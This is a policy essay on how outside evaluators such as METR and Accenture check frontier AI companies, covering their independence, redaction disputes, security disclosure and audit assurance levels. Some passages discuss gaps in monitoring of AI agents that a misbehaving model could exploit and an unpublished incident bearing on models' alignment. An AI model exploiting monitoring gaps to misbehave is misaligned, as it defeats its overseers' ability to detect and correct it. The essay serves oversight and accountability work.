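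OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate, because the rating obliged it to strengthen its security and delay some of its work, although a reputation for dangerous ability can also attract customers. A company has a stronger motive to wrongly conclude that a model is still below a threshold, and outsiders would find that error harder to check. AISI's method could have exposed a false "not Critical" rating if the model had succeeded, but it could not have confirmed that such a rating was correct if the model had failed, because the testers might not have drawn out its full abilities.

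### What evaluators could settle and what readers must trust

Inside access was most useful for checking claims about events and documents. METR could count the agents that joined an attack and compare a private statement with a public one. It could do both without an agreed theory of AI risk, and it could publish enough for readers to see why the earlier account was wrong or incomplete. An evaluator could check a company's monitoring coverage or its safety committee's records in the same way.

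Estimates drawn from a company's data were harder to settle. METR's work at Anthropic makes it hard to argue that nothing has changed since 2025, but the public evidence is still consistent with the pace of progress rising by a third or tripling. Readers can narrow that range only by trusting METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

Outsiders need even more trust in an evaluator when it agrees that a risk is low. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the July models has some value, because METR had seen the private report and was willing to criticize it on another point. Inside access gave METR better information on which to base its opinion, but METR still couldn't observe whether that opinion was right, because a small risk of catastrophe may leave no trace in a company's records for years.

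Readers also have to trust that the evaluator saw everything important, and the evaluator has to trust the company for that. METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented and found OpenAI very forthcoming. But a company that was hiding something would also want to look forthcoming, and it would know better than the evaluator which files to leave out. METR noticed that OpenAI's first sets of data were incomplete, and OpenAI helped fill the gaps. After its 2025 pilot review at Anthropic, METR warned that its own review practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer that tried to game them.

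## Can an evaluator chosen by the company be independent?

METR examined Anthropic and OpenAI at their invitation, and either company could have refused. This doesn't make METR's findings wrong, but readers need to know how free an evaluator is when the company it is examining sets the terms.

An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who decides which questions it will cover, who provides the evidence and who decides what the public may read. A company can give up control of some of these and keep the rest. For example, a nonprofit that takes no money from the company may see only the files the company hands over. A well-paid consulting firm may see almost everything but need the company's permission to publish any of it.

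A company's choice of evaluator can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic may have had a good reason. But if a company worked only with evaluators it expected to be lenient, its published evaluations would look better than they should.

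### The dispute over publication

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

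Outside experts wanted firmer terms for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic. By September 18, they had responded with a letter setting conditions, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

On October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. If the sources are right, the companies spent weeks negotiating for a power they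 had publicly renounced.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that those it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. OpenAI's statement does not cover small cuts, which can matter just as much if they remove the number on which a conclusion depends.

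Anthropic's reply also gave the company too much credit. METR had been reviewing its risk reports for a year, but the terms of a METR review published a week later still let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had started work before the company announced better terms, and they expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

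A company's power to veto publication makes published reviews harder to interpret, even if the company never uses it. If a company blocked one review in ten, evaluators could truthfully write in the other nine that the company had cut nothing, and readers would never learn about the tenth.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target for thieves, and METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Another of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

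Two of the protections under discussion would weaken the evaluations. One would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. An engineer might be less willing to admit that the team had skipped a test if a colleague were listening. The other would stop evaluators inside one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also make companies' controls harder to compare and leave evaluators more dependent on the one company that had let them in.

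At least some AI companies seem to have accepted less control. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters and already used by some labs, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR on October 15, two days after the Reuters report. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

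Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its conclusions, but it can remove commercially sensitive evidence, and it gives computing power and training as examples of sensitive subjects. The headline of Boero (2026), *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, was therefore only partly right that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. If METR found that a change in training had made a model harder to monitor, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic might remove the description of the change. Readers would then have trouble judging how serious the problem was or whether other companies had it too.

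METR has the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material, which makes redactions less misleading. METR used this right in November to warn readers how much of the evidence about Anthropic's research speed they could not see.

The terms of METR's pilot with several companies earlier in the year were weaker. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluators noted a redaction only if they considered it highly relevant to their conclusions about risk, so the report omits some interesting supporting details without a note. The companies saw the draft a week before publication, for information, not approval. But any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, which gave each company something close to a veto over the part about itself.

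Anthropic has compared the new arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison holds for access but not for authority. American bank examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Their reports are usually confidential, but the regulator can order the bank to fix what they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Its influence comes mainly from what it publishes, so limits on publication do more harm here than they would in banking.

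Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, similarly argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would check. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, which the October terms did not change, but goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. Seven weeks later, METR publicly corrected the impression left by Anthropic's August risk report, which no outsider could have done without access.

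### METR and Accenture

Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture, the consulting firm it named in September as its first embedded evaluator, but their finances are very different.

| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Payment | Donors, with free use of models from AI companies | Anthropic |
| Scope | METR chooses its methods, within the access Anthropic allows | Attacks on new models, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards |
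| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Staff work inside the company, with no agreed standard for what they may see |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories | Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports by new evaluators |

METR is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. In August 2026, it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. It could therefore probably survive financially if it lost Anthropic's goodwill, but it would lose the access that makes much of its work possible.

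METR's personal connections are harder to measure. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator too lenient, whereas donors who fear AI might reward it for alarming results.

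Accenture's conflict of interest is simpler. Anthropic pays it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As a large customer, Accenture has reason to want to know about a model's dangers, but a harsh report could endanger a valuable contract and raise questions about a tool it has given its staff.

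Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the arrangement. It said that the money should come from a pooled fund or the government, and that it was paying Accenture itself because neither source existed yet. A month later, it set out a general rule that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a very large firm and would survive without Anthropic, but the team doing the evaluation may depend heavily on the contract.

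Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, but independent directors must do the hiring.

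Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports is also hard to justify. A newcomer may well misunderstand a model, and the company should have a chance to point out mistakes before publication. An early copy and a right to reply would be enough for that. A right of approval would also let the company block a correct report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants normally hire and pay the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting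 Firms*.

They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system. For the other, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward or punish them.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

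Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most.

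The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A reformer who copied only the central fund, for example, might not get the same result.

### What carries over to AI

The auditor's incentive to please the client applies most directly to AI. A plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without a bribe, because the auditor knew the plant could hire someone else the next year. An AI company that chooses and pays its evaluator has the same power. The problem is more serious for a firm such as Accenture, which earns money from the company it evaluates, than for METR, which doesn't.

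Repeat checks would also work for some AI controls. A second evaluator could recount how many training runs a company monitored, inspect another sample of access records or run the same attacks on a safeguard. If the results differed greatly, one of the evaluators would need to explain why. Repeat checks would work much less well for a judgment that the risk of losing control of a model is low. Engineers in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no instrument for measuring that risk and no legal limit to compare it with.

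Random assignment is also harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and a large pool of auditors doing fairly routine work. There are only a few frontier developers and perhaps a handful of organizations that could assess them. Those organizations have different skills, so a random draw might send biosecurity specialists to examine a company's monitoring of its coding agents.

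The experiment is an even weaker guide to whether honest reports would make AI companies safer. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so a heavy polluter had reason to fear a truthful audit. Under the White House accord, an auditor's bad report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Plants in Gujarat also had to be audited, but an AI company can decline an evaluation, as Anthropic did in September.

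### Would the proposed remedies work?

The White House accord does not address auditors' qualifications. Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls for filling that gap with minimum requirements, published methods, independent reviews of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would profit if they became the norm. The accord does have a gap, but Schellman's conflict of interest is a reason to be careful about who writes the entry requirements for evaluators. If accounting firms wrote them, they might exclude technical groups such as METR, whose staff reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face from the agents' transcripts. Desai accepts that neither technical skill nor auditing experience qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system, and warns against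 a process too expensive for small developers.

Accreditation would probably improve evaluators' competence more than their honesty. Gujarat's environmental auditors needed the regulator's approval, and most still misreported. But competence is a problem in AI evaluation. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has noted that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She also warned that testing only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An accreditor could require evaluators to show that they can test the complete system.

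Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy, and companies could start at once. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins. For Accenture, a useful disclosure would include the fee, the length of the contract and the value of its other business with Anthropic. Critics could then make specific objections, as Gyges did against METR using METR's own disclosure. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict or show whether it affected the result.

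A pooled fund would break the link between a company's payment and a particular report. Developers could pay in according to their revenue or use of computing power, and the fund would pay the evaluators. It would need managers the developers could not replace, or the developers could jointly cut off an evaluator they all disliked. Anthropic plans to propose, by December 15, 2026, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

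Who pays an evaluator matters less if the company still chooses the evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends a federal law requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A developer could no longer refuse evaluation entirely, but the word "engage" seems to let it pick the most lenient evaluator that qualifies.

Someone other than the company would have to assign the evaluator to close that gap. A government agency is the obvious candidate, but it may be biased. Political hostility to effective altruism could keep capable evaluators off the list, and an administration that wanted American companies to move quickly might prefer lenient ones. The weakness of an industry body is that the companies would run it.

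A practical compromise would be to let the company choose its main evaluator and have an outside body choose a second one to recheck a sample of the work. This borrows the repeat checks from Gujarat without requiring a large pool of evaluators. The main evaluator would know that the second might examine the same records, so writing a lenient report would carry some risk. The company would have to give the second evaluator the same access, and it would be unlikely to keep doing so for long unless the law required it.

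A company gives up almost nothing by letting an evaluator state that material was cut, and METR already has this right at Anthropic. The right should cover every redaction, however small, and let the evaluator explain whether the missing material makes the conclusion stronger or weaker. Evaluators also need the right to announce that a company refused a request, ended an evaluation early or blocked a report, because the public won't learn about a blocked report if evaluators can only disclose redactions in published ones.

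## Does publishing safety controls make them weaker?

Publishing some details of a safety control would weaken it by helping attackers, just as a list of a building's alarm settings and broken locks would help a burglar. But much of what outsiders want to know, such as how many training runs a company monitors or who can stop a release, would be little help to an attacker. Companies also keep information private for reasons unrelated to security, so when readers learn that a company has removed a passage from a report, they still need to know whether it had a good reason.

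### Three arguments for secrecy

The most familiar argument is that disclosure helps attackers. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work "could be useful to malicious actors". An attacker needs to find only one gap that the defender has missed. Publication is also permanent, whereas a company that discloses too little can publish more later. If the danger is a biological weapon or a stolen model, even a small increase in an attacker's chances could outweigh a large gain in public knowledge.

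AI companies' own models may also read what the companies publish. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some of the work its models do as agents, but it describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. It wanted to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. A model that knew where the monitoring was weak could exploit those weaknesses if it ever tried to misbehave.

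A separate argument is that disclosure gives trade secrets to rivals, and these can include safety controls. Suppose a developer spends two years building a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons but rarely refuses chemistry students. Customers would value it, and a rival that could copy it from a published description would benefit without paying to develop it. If this happened often, companies would have less reason to fund such work and might be more reluctant to give evaluators access.

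The public usually gains when a rival copies a safety control, which weakens this argument. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies already read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how they handle problems such as monitoring, but rarely find enough detail. Trade secrecy is therefore easier to defend for methods that make models more capable than for methods that make them safer.

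The third argument is that disclosure speeds up other developers' dangerous work. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), defended the redactions in METR's report on the company's research speed by saying that the missing information "could accelerate other AI developers". This would harm the public as well as Anthropic. If Anthropic has found ways to improve its models twice as fast, publishing them could help every other developer do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. If a rival gained six months, everyone else would have six months less to prepare for its next models. Anthropic has a principled reason to withhold this information, since it says that the industry is moving too fast.

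Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is sincere about this, because information that would speed up a reckless developer would also help a careful one compete for Anthropic's customers. White gave both reasons for the same redactions, also calling the information "highly commercially sensitive."

The three arguments justify keeping information from different people. Attackers could be anywhere, so public documents have to omit details that would help them. A company needs to keep trade secrets only from competitors, and methods of speeding up research only from people who could use them to build more capable models. None of these arguments is a strong reason to refuse a confidential copy to someone who neither attacks computer systems nor builds AI, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

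### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long had a rule that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, the secret setting that locks and unlocks messages. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued for this in 1883, when writing about military ciphers. An army could change a key quickly, but it could not count on keeping the design secret, because many people had to use it and the enemy might capture a copy. Similarly, a good door lock should keep out a burglar who has studied the manufacturer's drawings but doesn't have the key.

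Modern encryption follows this principle. The US government chose its main encryption standard, AES, through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates. The design is public, and its users keep only their keys secret.

A frontier developer can apply the same test to its controls. For example, a rule that three people must approve any copying of model weights should still work when a thief knows about it. A control that works only while its existence is secret could fail as soon as one unhappy employee talked about it. If a company refuses to describe a control even in outline, the control may therefore be too fragile to rely on.

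But Kerckhoffs's principle is about what designers should assume and does not require anyone to publish everything. Passwords and access codes are keys and must stay secret. Detection settings, such as the number of refused requests that triggers an account review, are similar to keys because an attacker could benefit from knowing them and the company can change them easily. Unpatched flaws also need to stay secret, but only temporarily. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly report it privately, give the developer a fixed time to repair it, often 90 days, and then publish it.

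The principle also fits AI safeguards less well than it fits ciphers. Without the key, an attacker has practically no chance of breaking a good modern cipher. AI safeguards are much less reliable, as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra showed. A classifier also has no small key that the company can replace. Its behavior depends on its learned weights, so if these leaked, the company might have to train a new classifier. A company can reasonably keep a classifier's inner workings private and publish its purpose and failure rate, but it should still test how well the classifier would work after a leak.

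### When does disclosure help security?

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to work out when openness makes a system more secure. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) compares a hidden pit with a hidden camera. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but others will walk around it once they hear about it. An intruder can come and go without noticing a hidden camera, so secrecy protects a camera for longer than it protects a pit.

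The safeguards on a public chatbot are more like the pit. Anyone with an account can see which requests the model refuses, so attackers will learn something about the safeguards whether or not the company describes them. A company's background monitoring is more like the camera. An attacker whose account is closed may never learn how the company detected them, and the company would lose this advantage if it published its detection settings.

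Swire also points out that a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones, so that what attackers have learned goes out of date. An AI company can similarly change its detection settings regularly. This also makes it safer to show the settings to evaluators, because a leak would do less lasting damage.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, reduced the problem to two questions: how much would disclosure help attackers, and how much would it help defenders? The answers give four cases, shown here with examples from AI:

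| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the name of the committee that approves releases | Open source: a general method for monitoring AI agents |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the location of decoy model weights | Information sharing: a new flaw that affects several developers |

In the "information sharing" case, it is best to tell the defenders without telling the attackers. In Swire's account, secrecy works best in a setting like an army, which can reliably identify its own members and order them to improve their defenses. Openness works better when a system has many users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or order users to act.

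Much like the army, a frontier developer knows who is on its security team and can tell them to fix a weakness, which supports keeping the details of weight security private. But it cannot order a rival to adopt better monitoring. With so few frontier developers, a private channel for sharing such methods should be possible, but Cotra says companies have tried this and found it very difficult. Publication may therefore be the most practical way to reach other defenders when a monitoring method would help attackers only slightly.

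Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's claim that there was "no logical or necessary difference" between cybersecurity and physical security. Aitel pointed out that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know that someone has broken into their computer. This difference is important for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, but it doesn't clearly favor secrecy or openness. Publishing the defenses could lead to more undetected thefts, while a company that keeps them secret could go on trusting a defense that has already failed. Letting outsiders test the defenses privately would reduce the danger of misplaced trust without giving thieves a description to study.

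The four cases in the table concern only security. Publishing the name of the committee that approves releases helps neither attackers nor defenders much, but it lets the public know who is responsible for a bad decision. Swire accepts that openness may be justified for reasons other than security.

### A worked example

The effects on attackers and defenders can pull in opposite directions, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of serious attacks on a safeguard succeed while its design is secret. Publishing the design helps attackers and raises the rate to 12%. But there is also a 50% chance that an outside expert will spot a weakness and prompt a fix, which would cut the rate to 6%. The expected rate after publication is then:

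0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 6% = 9%

On average, publishing a safeguard is slightly better than keeping it secret, but there is a 50% chance that no fix comes and publishing leaves the safeguard weaker than before.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If only one of them changes at a time, secrecy becomes the better choice when:

- the chance of a fix is less than one in three;
- publication raises the success rate to more than 14% before any fix;
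- the fix leaves the success rate above 8%;
- the fix takes more than four months to arrive, counting all attacks over the first year and assuming that they are evenly spread;
- publication attracts at least 12 extra attacks for every 100, since 9% of 112 is slightly more than 10.

The chance of a fix probably varies most between controls. Many researchers would study the design of a safeguard on a popular chatbot, and the company could act on what they found. A detailed plan of one company's server rooms would interest thieves but few others. Some weaknesses also have no known fix, and publishing the details of those mainly helps attackers.

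A company can also show the design to a few outside experts in confidence. Suppose attackers learn nothing from this, so their success rate stays at 10% unless the experts prompt a fix. If the experts have a 40% chance of prompting the same fix, the expected rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 6% = 8.4%, which is lower than with publication. In this example, private review is better than publication if its chance of prompting the fix is above 25%, which is half of publication's chance.

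A company can't justify complete secrecy just by showing that publication is dangerous, because it could choose private review instead. Supporters of publication need to show that a wider audience would find many more weaknesses than a few good reviewers would, or that the public needs the details for some other reason.

### What can companies safely publish?

The answer depends on the kind of information, and most safety controls involve several kinds.

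| Information | Likely harm from disclosure | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Governance rules, such as who approves a release | Very low | Everyone |
| Risk thresholds | Low, unless they include technical details of weapons | Everyone, without those details |
| Test results | Low for scores, methods in outline and error ranges; higher for test questions and full transcripts | Everyone for the results; evaluators for the questions and transcripts |
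| Safeguard design | Low for an outline; moderate to high for inner workings and unfixed weaknesses | Everyone for the outline and failure rates; evaluators and, where useful, other developers for the rest |
| Detection settings | High until the company changes them | The staff who run the system and the evaluators who test it |
| Weight-security details, such as access credentials and the layout of defenses | High, because one successful theft is permanent | Responsible staff; a few vetted evaluators or government experts for what they need to test, but not working credentials |

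For example, a company that monitors its AI agents could publish its rule that every agent is monitored, the percentage it actually monitors and how often the monitors catch planted misbehavior. It could share the design with other developers but restrict the alarm settings to its staff and evaluators. An attacker or a model couldn't tell from the coverage figure where the gaps are.

Test results are the hardest to divide into what to publish and what to keep private. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that outsiders who repeat a company's test may need details such as the exact prompts and scoring rules. They may find that the company ran the test incorrectly or that a small change in the prompts alters the result. But published prompts could end up in the training data of future models, which would make the test less reliable,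 and some biological tests contain dangerous information. Companies should therefore publish enough for readers to understand what a score means, and give the full test to evaluators who can repeat it. Repeating the test matters most when a model has scored just below a risk threshold, because a small mistake could change the decision.

Companies should be more open about their safety thresholds. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company will add protections if its model doubles a novice's chance of completing a laboratory task, so security is not a good reason to word thresholds vaguely.

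Some entries in the table should change with time. Anthropic was right to withhold the specific weaknesses in its monitoring while they could still do harm. Once it has fixed a weakness, it could publish what was wrong and how long the problem lasted, provided the description wouldn't help anyone exploit a similar one. Readers would learn how quickly the company repairs its controls.

### Can "security" hide embarrassment or commercial interest?

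A company usually decides for itself what is too sensitive to publish, so it could use security as an excuse for secrecy. Swire argued in 2001 that companies with monopoly power would tend to hide more about their systems than is best for society, and that government agencies, which face no market test, would do the same. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) distinguishes a "security motive" for secrecy from a "competitive motive". The two are largely independent, so a company may have a strong commercial reason to hide something that would not help an attacker.

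Anthropic (2025) made a similar distinction in its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It said text could be redacted if it might directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it might reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic gave the full text to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This standard is sensible, but a company can still leave out embarrassing information without formally redacting it.

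For example, METR found that only the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report admitted that AI might already have more than doubled the company's rate of progress. It is hard to see how publishing this would have helped an attacker or taught a rival to work faster. Leaving it out did not make anyone safer, though that doesn't prove Anthropic was avoiding embarrassment.

A company can also redact more than it needs to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models. The model criticized Anthropic for redacting the whole account of an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, and suggested that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version. A model's opinion of its own developer's report is weak evidence, and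 the review took only 24 minutes, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair. An abstract account could describe what kind of misbehavior occurred, whether monitors caught it and what the company changed, without revealing the details that made the incident sensitive.

The companies' best reply is that risk evidence and trade secrets often overlap. To show that AI is speeding up a company's research, an evaluator may have to explain how, which is just what a rival would want to know. One of Reuters' sources said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that outsiders may be unable to reproduce some results perfectly without seeing a company's intellectual property. A heavily redacted report is therefore not in itself evidence of bad faith.

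But a company can often separate a finding from the method behind it. METR published its conclusion that faster growth in computing power did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. Readers learned something important about the cause without rivals learning much about how Anthropic trains its models. When the finding and the method can't be separated, there is reason to show the evidence to fewer people, but that need not mean only one evaluator outside the company.

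Anthropic's dispute with the British committee is about this point. On November 27, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White refused to provide either the report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, recognizing the case against publication but arguing that it did not rule out giving the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

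Byrne has the better argument about confidentiality. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so showing it the information could accelerate other developers only if the information leaked. Anthropic could reasonably worry about a leak, and might doubt that politicians could assess the technical evidence, but White raised neither concern in the letter and didn't claim that the missing passages would help attackers. Anthropic could offer a supervised reading with a technical adviser, which would greatly reduce the risk of a leak. Byrne's accusation about the company's priorities is harder to assess, because a developer that sincerely feared a faster race might redact the same passages as one that cared only about its lead.

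Evaluators can help by examining the redactions. METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's five redactions on their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. This would work better if companies said for each redaction whether they feared attackers, the loss of a trade secret or faster progress elsewhere. An evaluator could then ask what an attacker would gain from the passage, or whether rivals already knew the supposed secret.

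Companies could also give each redaction a review date. A redaction that hides an unpatched flaw should normally end soon after the flaw is fixed, while one that protects a research method might last until other developers have discovered the method. SB 53 doesn't require companies to say when the reason for a redaction will expire.

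## How could a private control be verified without being published?

When a company shows a safety control to an auditor instead of publishing it, the public hears only the auditor's conclusion. A finding of "no problems" could be based on two weeks of reading documents or two years of inspecting every system. Readers therefore need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated and what the auditor accepted without checking.

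### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor can find | What the auditor still trusts | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Most of what the company says | $300,000–$600,000 |
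| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs; computing records; staff interviews | Months | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, policies that staff ignore | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring tools and chips are sound | Several million dollars a year |
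| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. An auditor could report at AAL-3 that a company's safeguards were terrible.

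Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. That level is consistent with METR's warning that a developer could have gamed the review. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research speed is harder to classify. It included the interviews and computing data characteristic of AAL-2, but METR relied on Anthropic's own scores for its unreleased models.

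The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its January 2026 forecast was that AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of that year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

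The paper's most useful warning is about what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the system it examined but wrong about the company. The auditor might test a well-guarded public product while staff use a version with more permissions and fewer filters, or test a product whose filters the company relaxes a week later. The paper therefore recommends that auditors examine whole companies and that an audit's conclusion lapse when the conditions it depended on change.

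### Choices in a compliance review

A company that invites an auditor in must also decide what counts as a pass and what happens after a failure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by GovAI, examines these choices for compliance reviews and groups the options into three packages. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate.

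| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes, public documents | Also written procedures and staff interviews | Also internal messages, system logs, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests |
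| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of controls based on it | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No work has to wait | Some work waits until a few key areas comply | Some work waits until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

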